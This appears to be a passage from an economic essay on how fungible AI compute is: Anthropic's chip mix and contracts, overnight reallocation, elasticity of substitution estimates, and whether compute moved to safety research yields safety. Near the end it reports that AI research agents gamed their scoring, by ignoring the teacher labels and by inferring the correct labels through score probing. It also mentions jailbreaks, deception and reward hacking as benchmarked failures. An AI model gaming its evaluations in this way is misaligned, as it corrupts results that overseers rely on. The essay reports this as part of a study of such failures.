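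Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, with the rest split between Nvidia chips and TPUs. If so, an experiment written only for Nvidia chips could have run on less than half of the fleet until someone adapted it. OpenAI had less of this problem because it mostly used Nvidia chips.

Anthropic has already done most of the work of writing software for several chip families, which makes each further move cheaper. That work also gives the company a reason to stay with the families it knows. CNA's *Anthropic to use Google's AI chips worth tens of billions* reports that when Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs, it cited price, efficiency and its experience of training and serving models on them. Williamson would class that experience as a specific asset in its own right, because it belongs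 to the engineers and loses value if the company changes chips.

Even a company experienced in running models on several kinds of chip makes mistakes. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had intermittently made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. At the time it served Claude on Trainium, Nvidia chips and TPUs, and aimed to give users the same quality on all of them.

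Two of the bugs came from the TPU software. In late August Anthropic installed a faster way of generating text on some of its TPU servers, but one setting was wrong. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a user who asked a question in English might find a few Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The other bug involved the step that picks out the most probable next tokens. Some of the calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. When its engineers removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the cause, they exposed a hidden fault in the compiler that sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

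The remaining bug had more to do with how Anthropic had set up its servers than with the type of chip. Anthropic sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer conversations. This misrouting affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A server prepared for one kind of request gave worse answers to another, which makes it a good example of a specific asset within a single family of chips.

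Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. The bugs took up engineers' time and made some answers worse, but wasted very few chip-hours. Researchers have more reason to worry about such bugs than customers do, because safety research often depends on detecting rare or small changes in behaviour. Someone who tests one version of a model on TPUs and another on Nvidia chips might mistake a difference between the chips for a difference between the models.

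### Day and night

Customers use AI models mostly during the day, so a developer with enough chips for the busiest hour has spare chips at night. A chip-hour is therefore worth more at busy times. Large training runs, by contrast, need many chips for weeks on end, and all of them sit idle if any essential part fails.

DeepSeek's account of its serving system includes one of the few public measurements of how much compute moves between these uses. DeepSeek serves on every available server during the day and releases some of them for research and training at night. Over 24 hours at the end of February 2025, it used at most 278 servers and 226.75 on average, with eight H800 chips in each. The share of the peak fleet's time that serving left free was therefore

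1 − (226.75 ÷ 278) = 18.4%

which is about 51 servers on average, or 9,840 chip-hours over the day. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes for renting an H800, they would cost just under $20,000. If DeepSeek freed all of these hours in one stretch of eight hours at night, researchers would have about 1,230 chips to themselves, more than half of the peak serving fleet.

These figures cover a single day and are upper limits on what research received, since some servers presumably sat idle while switching jobs. Conditions at DeepSeek also made switching easier, because all its serving chips were of one type and it ran its models on them at the same numerical precision it had used in training.

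Anthropic does something similar on a much larger scale. Albergotti's *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (2025) reports that most of the million Trainium2 chips Amazon had supplied by October 2025 served customers. In the evening Anthropic used some of them for training runs, which it paused when demand rose again the next day. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

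Pausing a run wastes little work, because training software regularly saves the model and the settings needed to continue. Engineers lose only the work since the last save and the time it takes to reload. If that comes to half an hour each night, a run with ten hours a night loses 5% of its chip time. Delay is a bigger problem, especially for a company in a hurry to release a model, because a run that gets ten hours out of 24 takes 2.4 times as long as one that never stops. Smaller experiments that finish overnight avoid this delay.

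If Anthropic's demand varied as much as DeepSeek's, about 18% of its serving fleet's time would be free. At most 34% of Anthropic's compute goes to users, so this would be at most about 6% of the total, compared with roughly 4% for safety research. The real figure is probably lower, because Anthropic has customers in many time zones and their busy hours overlap less. The hours also wouldn't be free for safety research, because Anthropic already uses them to train models.

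Chips can also be moved the other way, from research to customers during the day, but the supply still sets a limit. Axios notes that Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, and that OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. It is much easier to delay an experiment from noon to midnight than to delay a job for a customer, who can go elsewhere.

### Paying for chips regardless of use

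Anthropic's contracts offer a rough test of Williamson's theory. If long, strict contracts are a response to specificity, the strictest ones should cover the chips that the fewest other companies can use. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to list when Anthropic can leave each deal. The table shows the seven largest deals with stated exit terms.

| Supplier | Chips | Size | Ends | When Anthropic can leave early |
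|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | about $161.2bn | five years after each lease starts | only on default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | up to $120.5bn | 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | Google TPUs | at least $114.5bn | July 2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110bn | April 2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
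| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9bn | May 2033 | on a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia | up to $44.6bn | 2033 | on a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | Nvidia | about $41.3bn | 2034 | mostly if Lambda fails to secure its site in time |

Anthropic cannot easily leave any of the $386 billion of TPU and Trainium deals. It can leave the SpaceX contract at short notice, and that contract makes up nearly half of the $251 billion of Nvidia deals. Nvidia's chips have the most potential users, so this is roughly the pattern the theory predicts. Trainium is probably the most specific of the three chips. Epoch AI calculates that if half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 was Trainium2, Anthropic was using about 58% of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed. Amazon would struggle to find another customer of that size.

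But the contracts with Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda are also strict, and they cover Nvidia chips that almost any AI company could use. Scarcity is a simpler explanation for those contracts, because when chips are short, a supplier can insist on a long commitment whether or not the chips have other uses. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that cloud companies used to rent chips without long commitments but now ask even small startups for multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% of the price up front.

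According to Epoch AI, a special company borrows from investors, buys TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The investors can take the racks if Anthropic stops paying. They would be unlikely to accept the racks as security if nobody else could use them, but the deal also includes a limited promise of support from Broadcom, which supplies the racks, so the lenders apparently did not want to rely on resale value alone.

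How much Anthropic owes depends on what one counts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September, covers six suppliers and an earlier, smaller version of the SpaceX deal. MarketWatch's October total of $807 billion combines minimums, maximums and estimates, as IBTimes UK points out. The newsletter post *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, by econjared, puts the total at $795 billion, with $516 billion of it broadly impossible to cancel. In November, Anthropic disclosed $895 billion in commitments through 2045, nearly $450 billion of it due by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1*.

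These terms restrict how Anthropic spends its money much more than how it uses its chips. If it spends less than the agreed minimum with Google, it has to pay the difference. If a regulator ordered Anthropic to halve its compute use, the company would therefore save very little that it could spend on safety researchers or outside testers. An order to use the same chips for something else would not change its bill.

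Commitments this long can also leave a company with the wrong equipment, as Anthropic's prospectus warns. That risk has probably grown, since Anthropic is moving from a cloud-only model towards data centres and chips it leases directly. A cloud customer who needs different machines can ask for them when the next contract comes up, but a company with a five-year lease on racks of TPUs has to find a use for them. If a safety team needed chips with more memory in 2028, it might have to wait for new ones or rent them separately while the company was still paying for equipment suited to an earlier kind of training.

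A developer's total compute also changes slowly when its plans change. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic had bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that its compute did not fluctuate with demand during a quarter. In the short run, a developer that wants more compute for safety research therefore has to take it from another use or pay more for short-term rentals.

The chips that cloud companies use to run Claude products are even harder to redirect, because Anthropic may not control them. Epoch AI indirectly estimates that these chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million that year, and Epoch AI estimates that partners receive 20% to 40% of the revenue from these products, which implies revenue of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses a figure of about $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's serving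 revenue. The share of total compute is lower because less than half of Anthropic's compute went to serving. If the products' revenue was $1.8 billion, they would have brought in about 40% of serving revenue, and their share of compute would be nearer 15%.

Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft used chips equal to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet to serve OpenAI's models. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from that service. OpenAI could not reasonably count those chips as its own in any plan to give more compute to safety research.

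### Chips that change hands

The best evidence that chips are not tied to one company is Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. xAI built the Colossus data centres in Tennessee to train its Grok models, which compete with Claude. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, became so popular in early 2026 that the company ran short of compute and had frequent outages. Anthropic and SpaceX were negotiating by late March and announced in May that Anthropic would rent more than 300 megawatts of capacity. Anthropic was using some of it within weeks.

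According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June while the capacity came online. Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at the second Colossus site while renting part of the capacity there to Anthropic. By October the companies had enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity.

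So within two to three months, a rival was able to use a data centre designed to train another company's models, and SpaceX preferred the rent to using all the chips itself. The short notice period is also consistent with both sides thinking they could find alternatives. But PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's capacity would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reconfiguration and slower responses. At the original price that is 2.4 to 4 months of rent, or 7% to 11% of a deal then worth up to $45 billion. PitchBook made the estimate before the deal grew, and it is not very precise because no such move has ever happened. It is still one of the few attempts to put a price on specificity in AI computing, and even the higher figure is far from a total loss.

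Competition can prevent a transfer of compute even when it is technically easy. According to the Hindustan Times article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Meta for compute, and Meta considered the request but decided not to supply any for now.

Smaller buyers can rent chips. Nvidia has released several faster chips since the H100 went on sale in 2022, but the consultancy SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% over the year to autumn 2026. If newer chips had made the H100 useless, its rent would probably have fallen. Plenty of people evidently had a good use for the chip, though the high rent also reflects how little else was available.

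Meanwhile, some startups had signed up for more compute than they needed, as insurance or because they expected demand that never came, and had to resell the excess. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported brokers' accounts of the same thing. A startup that had locked in autumn 2025 prices for several years could have sublet its H100s for up to 60% more than it was paying, before the broker's fee. Its chips would then have had negative specificity, since somebody else valued them more than it did.

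Some companies can be short of chips while others have too many, because long contracts allocate chips according to forecasts, and some forecasts are wrong. Subletting corrects part of the error, and suppliers also plan for such errors. A Nebius executive told The Information that Meta has promised to buy any chip capacity that Nebius, a cloud company, fails to sell to others. Nebius can therefore offer the capacity to other customers first, and can use Meta's promise to help it borrow money for construction.

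This market serves some buyers much better than others. In 2025 a startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 chips for two months and could not find a suitable contract, so Y Combinator arranged a cluster for its startups, which opened in July 2026. Some suppliers also ask for a guarantor who will pay if the startup cannot. A small non-profit that wants to test models for danger would look similar to a supplier, since it also needs a modest number of chips for a short time and has little credit. It would probably also pay more per hour than a large developer.

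Governments and charities have tried to fill this gap by lending compute or giving it away. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, has given outside safety researchers free use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to about 80 H100s by Epoch AI's method of counting. The UK government's AI Security Institute offered researchers up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits through its Alignment Project, which began in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, the full amount would rent a little under 400 H100s for a year. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, is much larger, with 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as the H100, but safety researchers share it with many other scientists. The whole machine has less than half a percent of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

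These schemes show that compute can reach safety researchers outside the big developers within the length of an ordinary grant. They work because the donated compute is general-purpose. Cloud credits let recipients choose their chips, and most academic software already runs on Nvidia hardware. A frontier developer would find it harder to lend part of its own fleet. Over half of Anthropic's, for example, was Trainium, and a developer's data centres also hold its unreleased models and its customers' data.

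### Hours, months or not at all

Ranking the moves by how long they take is more useful than asking whether chips in general are fungible. The times in the table assume that the developer wants to make the move, and several are inferences from the cases above.

| Move | Time needed | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability experiment to safety experiment on the same chips | hours | the abandoned experiment |
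| Serving to research at night, and back in the morning | hours | restarting; long runs finish later |
| Training cluster to serving, if the model already runs on those chips | hours to days | part of the network sits idle |
| Nvidia capacity from one company to another | two to three months | duplicate rent, reconfiguration |
| A model to a family of chips that is new to the developer | months or longer | engineers' time; errors in the answers |
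| Partner-run capacity to research | not without the partner's agreement | the partner's customers |
| Non-cancellable commitments to salaries or grants | not until the contracts end, mostly in the 2030s | nearly the whole payment |
| Serving-only chips to training | never | all of their value |

A company can shift computing power between uses on its own chips relatively quickly, and minimum shares for safety or for customers would require this kind of move. Turning computing power into something else, such as money for researchers, is among the slowest moves. A proposal to pace AI by changing what chips are used for would therefore burden a developer much less than one requiring it to give up chips.

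How easily compute can be moved also depends on the direction. Dean and Larsen's example takes compute from capability research and gives most of it to customers and safety work. Training clusters can do either job, so the developer would lose some of the value of its network but little else in the hardware. Moving compute back might be slower. If a company responded to several years of pacing by buying chips that can only run models, not train them, or by spreading its chips over small sites near its customers, it could not quickly return them to large training runs. A regulator who wants the slowdown to last might count that as an advantage, but a company that expects to resume at full speed would have a reason to keep buying training clusters and to pay for fast links that its customers may not need.

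## The view that compute, researchers and experiments need one another

A safety team may gain very little from receiving a thousand chips from a capability experiment, even if every chip works as fast in its new job as in its old one. Researchers still have to think of experiments worth running, write the code, notice when something goes wrong and work out what the results mean. If ten researchers can each handle one experiment a week, and each experiment takes 1,000 chip-hours, the team can use 10,000 chip-hours a week, and any more would go unused.

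In practice, researchers can work around this by running larger versions of an experiment, repeating it to check that the result wasn't luck, or trying twenty settings instead of picking the three most promising. They can also have AI agents write the code. All of these use chips in place of researchers' time, and the elasticity of substitution measures how well one can replace the other.

### The constant-elasticity function

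Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with this function:

output = [a × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

C is research compute, L is the researchers' labour, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much compute matters relative to labour. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is assumed to be the same for any mix of inputs. The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but the output approaches C^a × L^(1 − a) as σ approaches 1. Doubling both inputs always doubles the output.

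In this example, the weights are equal (a = ½), units are chosen so that compute, labour and output all start at 1, and compute then doubles while the staff stays the same. If σ is 2.58, the compute term becomes 2^0.61, or about 1.53. Its average with the labour term is 1.26, and raising that to the power 1.63 gives an output of 1.47. Output is √2, or 1.41, if σ is 1, and only 1.08 if σ is 0.1.

When σ is below 1, output also has a ceiling. The exponent on compute is negative, so the compute term shrinks towards zero as compute grows, and output cannot exceed (1 − a)^(σ/(σ − 1)) times the labour. At σ = 0.5, unlimited compute can only double output. At σ = 0.1, the ceiling is about 1.08, so the first doubling of compute brings almost all the possible gain.

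A balanced capability team that gives up half its compute loses about 27% of its output at σ = 2.58 and 46% at σ = 0.1. With a low elasticity, a developer could therefore nearly halve one team's output to raise another's by 8%. A regulator who wants capability research to slow down may not mind that loss, but an 8% gain is a poor return for safety.

All of this assumes that the safety team starts with a balanced mix of compute and staff. If it instead has only half the compute that would suit its staff, doubling its compute at σ = 0.1 raises output by 85%. When inputs need one another, the gain from adding more of one depends mostly on whether that input is in short supply.

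Gan's one-pool model implies values for σ. Its square-root rule for capability research is this function with σ = 1, equal weights and a fixed staff. Its rule for safety research, in which doubling compute speeds up learning by about a fifth, is close to the function with σ = 0.25.

### What four companies bought as chips became cheaper

Most people who estimate σ for AI research want to know about the opposite move, in which AI supplies vast numbers of researchers while the stock of chips stays the same. If progress then sped itself up, the result would be a *software intelligence explosion*. The same σ applies to both questions because the function has the same form for both inputs.

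Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate based on the behaviour of AI companies. They covered Google's DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That gave them fewer than 30 observations, each of one company in one year.

They inferred σ from prices. If a company does its research as cheaply as possible, its compute per researcher and its relative prices lie, in logarithms, on a straight line with slope σ:

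ln(C ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook and chip rental prices from Epoch AI. They took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They estimated a slope of 2.58, which means that when wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rises about 380-fold. This suggests that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

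Whitfill and Wu then changed the input. If researchers can learn little about a very large model from a very small one, a company's experiments have to grow with its largest models. They therefore counted near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs:

experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x is how many times smaller than a full-size run a test can be and still be informative enough. If a run a thousandth of the full size is enough, x is 1,000. With this input the estimate of σ fell to −0.10.

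A negative σ is impossible in theory, because it would mean that a company trying to save money uses relatively more of an input as its relative price rises. But the standard error is 0.18, or 0.42 when Whitfill and Wu allow for the guesswork in their data. The estimate is therefore compatible with zero, and they take it as a sign that experiments and researchers are close to perfect complements. It is also compatible with a σ of about 0.7, at which compute would still be quite useful to a fixed staff.

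The two versions reach different results because the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. The first version uses the price of compute, so companies were spending more on the input that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. The second version uses the price of a whole experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew faster than chips became cheaper. If the price of an operation halves while the largest model needs eight times as many operations, an experiment at a hundredth of that model's size costs four times as much. By this measure, companies were spending more on the input that had become more expensive, as they would if they could not do without it.

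### Weak points in the two estimates

The weakest data are on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The ratio is probably much too low, since OpenAI's final training runs used only about a tenth of its research and development compute that year. If the ratio is wrong by the same amount every year, the slope would not change, but it could if the true ratio changed over time.

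The constant ratio weakens the second version more. It fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at x ÷ 3 for every company and year, so research compute cancels out of the calculation. The estimate then depends only on how headcount varies with relative prices, after allowing for the size of training runs. The −0.10 means that companies employed very slightly more people when wages rose relative to the price of compute, which a fast-growing company might do for many reasons. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

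The first estimate changes with the method. It is 1.49 for 2020 onwards and 2.30 for DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best. A different calculation of compute prices gives 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements. The second estimate stays below 0.2 in every check.

A common cause, such as having better researchers, might also lead a company to pay more and buy more compute per person. Whitfill and Wu tried to remove this effect by using local wages to predict what each company had to pay, and got 2.77 for the first version and 0.13 for the second. They do not choose between the versions. The first uses somewhat better data, but the slope changed greatly when they took account of the size of training runs, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

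### How large an experiment has to be

The dispute is therefore about whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck mixed, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and may get better at it.

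Some improvements help large models more than small ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves more compute the larger the training run. A researcher who tested it only on small models would have underrated it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that algorithms have become about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. They add that companies' choices may partly explain the gap, because companies that expect to have more compute every year have little reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

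Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a good argument against this view. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years. If σ were close to zero with those experiments as the input, algorithmic progress should have slowed, however many researchers joined the field, but it did not. The main way to defend the near-zero estimate is to suppose that researchers became much better at learning from small runs. That would mean x rose, whereas Whitfill and Wu treat it as fixed.

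Forethought thinks estimates from other industries, such as an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, are too low for AI research. One reason is that, at 0.7, an unlimited number of brilliant researchers with today's chips could speed up progress only about sixfold. Forethought finds this implausible, since they could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and make all the code more efficient. Its own best guess is equivalent to a σ between about 0.83 and 1.

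That intuition is less persuasive for a safety team with more chips and the same staff, because it is harder to imagine what ten people would do with unlimited compute. Forethought also objects that the industrial estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, which makes them a poor guide to a world with millions of AI researchers. This objection has less force for a safety team whose chips double, because that change is within that range.

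Estimates over longer periods also tend to find higher elasticities. Forethought cites the economist Charles Jones's explanation that producers eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. A safety team given twice the chips might gain little in the first month but more after a year, once it had chosen projects that need a lot of compute.

### Chips that do the researchers' work

A developer can also use chips to run AI models that do some of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large number of tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Tadepalli sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. However much AI labour a company adds, research output cannot exceed

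L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the output of the people working alone. At σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times L if AI can do half of the tasks and about 62 times L if it can do 80%. For a rough idea of where companies stand, if the 26% of research and development work that Claude leads at Anthropic were also the share of tasks that AI could do, the ceiling would be 2.2 times L.

A safety team might have ten people and chips that run AI agents doing as much work as ten more. If AI can do half of the tasks, doubling the agents' chips raises output from 20 researchers' worth to about 27, because the ten people have to cover the half that only they can do. If AI can do more than two thirds of the tasks, output rises to 30, because the people can do whatever work the agents leave. Over that range, chips and researchers are perfect substitutes. Doubling the chips again would add the work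 of another 20 people only if AI could do at least 80% of the tasks. If AI could do just two thirds of them, it would add the work of about 16.

Tadepalli's model covers whether chips can replace researchers' thinking, but it leaves out the compute that experiments need. AI agents' ideas still need testing, and the tests use chips that could otherwise run more agents. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), further automation of coding matters less and less as a company runs short of compute for experiments.

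Companies are nevertheless moving compute into running coding models internally. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used this way had grown 100-fold in six months. They also describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of compute, while human contributors kept finding gains at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed. The agents' results are weak evidence because they came from a single run on one narrow task, but they are consistent with the idea that AI labour soon uses up the easy improvements.

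### Experiments that could measure the elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's findings "inconclusive". Two people who worked on the economics paper also wrote a July 2026 note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They do not think the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including experiments, is overwhelming.

The best test would be an experiment inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying how much labour and experimental compute teams get, then comparing their progress. In a simple version, some teams would continue as before, some would get twice the compute, some twice the staff, and the rest twice as much of both. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the price data, which is that companies choose their own mix of labour and compute for reasons outsiders can't see.

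Such a trial would be expensive, and people are hard to reassign, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. That would be cheaper, but the result would apply to people only if AI agents and human researchers depend on compute in the same way.

The cheapest proposed method is a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The production function converts their answers into an elasticity of substitution, σ. If a manager expects 100% more progress from doubling both, then expecting 41% more from doubling either alone implies σ = 1, and expecting about 20% more implies a σ of about 0.25. If doubling both would bring much less than twice the progress, the teams are probably duplicating each other's work. Managers may exaggerate the value of resources they want.

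In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) had already suggested allocating compute budgets to researchers at random. They also want tests of whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The results would bear directly on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Only a few companies have enough compute to run such tests at the largest scale.

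### Twice the chips for a safety team

The table applies the estimates to a safety team that keeps the same staff and starts with a balanced mix, with equal weights on compute and labour. A sixfold increase is roughly what the AI Futures Project's 25% minimum for safety research would require at Anthropic.

| Source of the elasticity | σ | Output with twice the chips | With six times | With unlimited chips |
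|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, compute as the input | 2.58 | 1.47 | 3.10 | no ceiling |
| The same, from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 1.44 | 2.79 | no ceiling |
| The same, with other compute prices | 0.89 | 1.40 | 2.33 | over 300 |
| American manufacturing, cited by Forethought | 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.07 | 5.0 |
| Tadepalli's baseline | 0.61 | 1.36 | 1.92 | 3.0 |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments as the input | about 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

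A team that doubles its chips gains between 36% and 47% whether the elasticity (σ) is 0.61 or 2.58, so the choice between those values hardly matters. It matters more whether σ is close to zero. With six times the chips the differences are larger, so a proposal to multiply safety compute several times over depends much more on the value of σ.

Equal weights may understate the value of compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If the company divides its budget well, compute's weight a should also be about two thirds, and doubling compute at σ = 1 would raise output by 59%.

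None of these figures comes from safety research. Cunningham and colleagues list the existing estimates for each part of their model, none of which is for safety teams. The value for safety teams could be higher or lower. Researchers who can study a problem in small models can run many experiments with little compute, while those who study behaviour that appears only in the most capable models need more compute with every generation.

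In the second group's view, a team that doubles its chips may still run fewer experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the size of a team's experiments grows at the same rate, a team whose chips double over a year can run only 40% to 50% as many experiments at the end of the year as at the start. A pacing rule that stopped the largest training runs from growing would let the same team run twice as many as at the start.

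## Whether compute moved to safety research produces safety

The estimates of how well chips can replace researchers are for whole AI companies, which mostly do capability research. Anthropic tested whether chips can replace safety researchers by giving AI agents chips and a safety problem, then comparing their results with people's. The agents did very well on problems where a computer could score each attempt. Models are much worse at deciding which safety research is worth doing, and extra chips help little with that.

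A regulator would also worry that moving chips to safety work might still speed up a company's progress towards more capable models, because some research makes models both safer and more capable.

### Nine copies of Claude and a weak teacher

People may one day have to train models that know more than they do, and they won't always be able to tell whether such a model's answers are right. Researchers study a small version of this problem, *weak-to-strong supervision*, by having a weak model teach a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The teacher labels training examples, for instance by marking which of two chatbot answers is better, and gets many of them wrong. The student learns from these labels, and its score is the share of the performance gap that it recovers:

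recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that is right 70% of the time then scores 0.5, because 70% is halfway between the two.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and scored 0.97. Running the agents and training the models cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents chose their own ideas, ran their own experiments, shared results on a forum and could have a server score their work as often as they liked. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, they all settled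 on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

Computing power clearly substituted for researchers' work here, at low cost. The methods worked less well elsewhere. On new datasets, the best one scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code, and another good one made the results on code worse. When Anthropic tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, results improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They also suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, so the test doesn't show that the best method would have failed.

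The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Some worked out the correct labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and someone had to find them and throw out the results.

### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

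Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about half an hour applying it to a small model on one Nvidia H200 chip, and received a score.

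The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability. The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) of the gap to a perfect score. All ten also improved performance on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

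Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher $150. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts per failure and the comparison uses their best. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

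In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is the closest test of how an AI company might use agents on its own models. However, it covered only the ten failures and used the same kind of audit that the agent was trying to do well on.

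### Why problems with a score absorb compute

An agent that can get a score from a server doesn't have to wait for anyone to judge its work, so more chips allow more attempts. But each extra attempt adds less than the one before. If the quality of attempts varied randomly along a bell curve, the best of 10 would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Agents do better than this because they learn from earlier attempts, but a noisy score makes the best attempt look better than it is.

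These experiments used little compute. The 1,601 methods in the August study took about 800 chip-hours to train, which would cost less than $2,500 at $3 an hour. The agents cost up to $9,600. The April experiment cost $18,000. Anthropic spent about that much on safety compute every 13 minutes in the first half of 2026, if safety research got roughly 4% of the company's compute. Raising that share to 25% would have added about $1.9 billion over the six months, enough for some 100,000 experiments of the same size.

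Researchers would then need either a very large number of problems with trustworthy scores or much bigger experiments. Bigger experiments are possible. Chen and colleagues also ran teams of 12 agents for a week on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. They warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Studying those failures would use many chips but allow far fewer attempts, so safety research could be slower than capability research, where it is easier to tell whether something worked.

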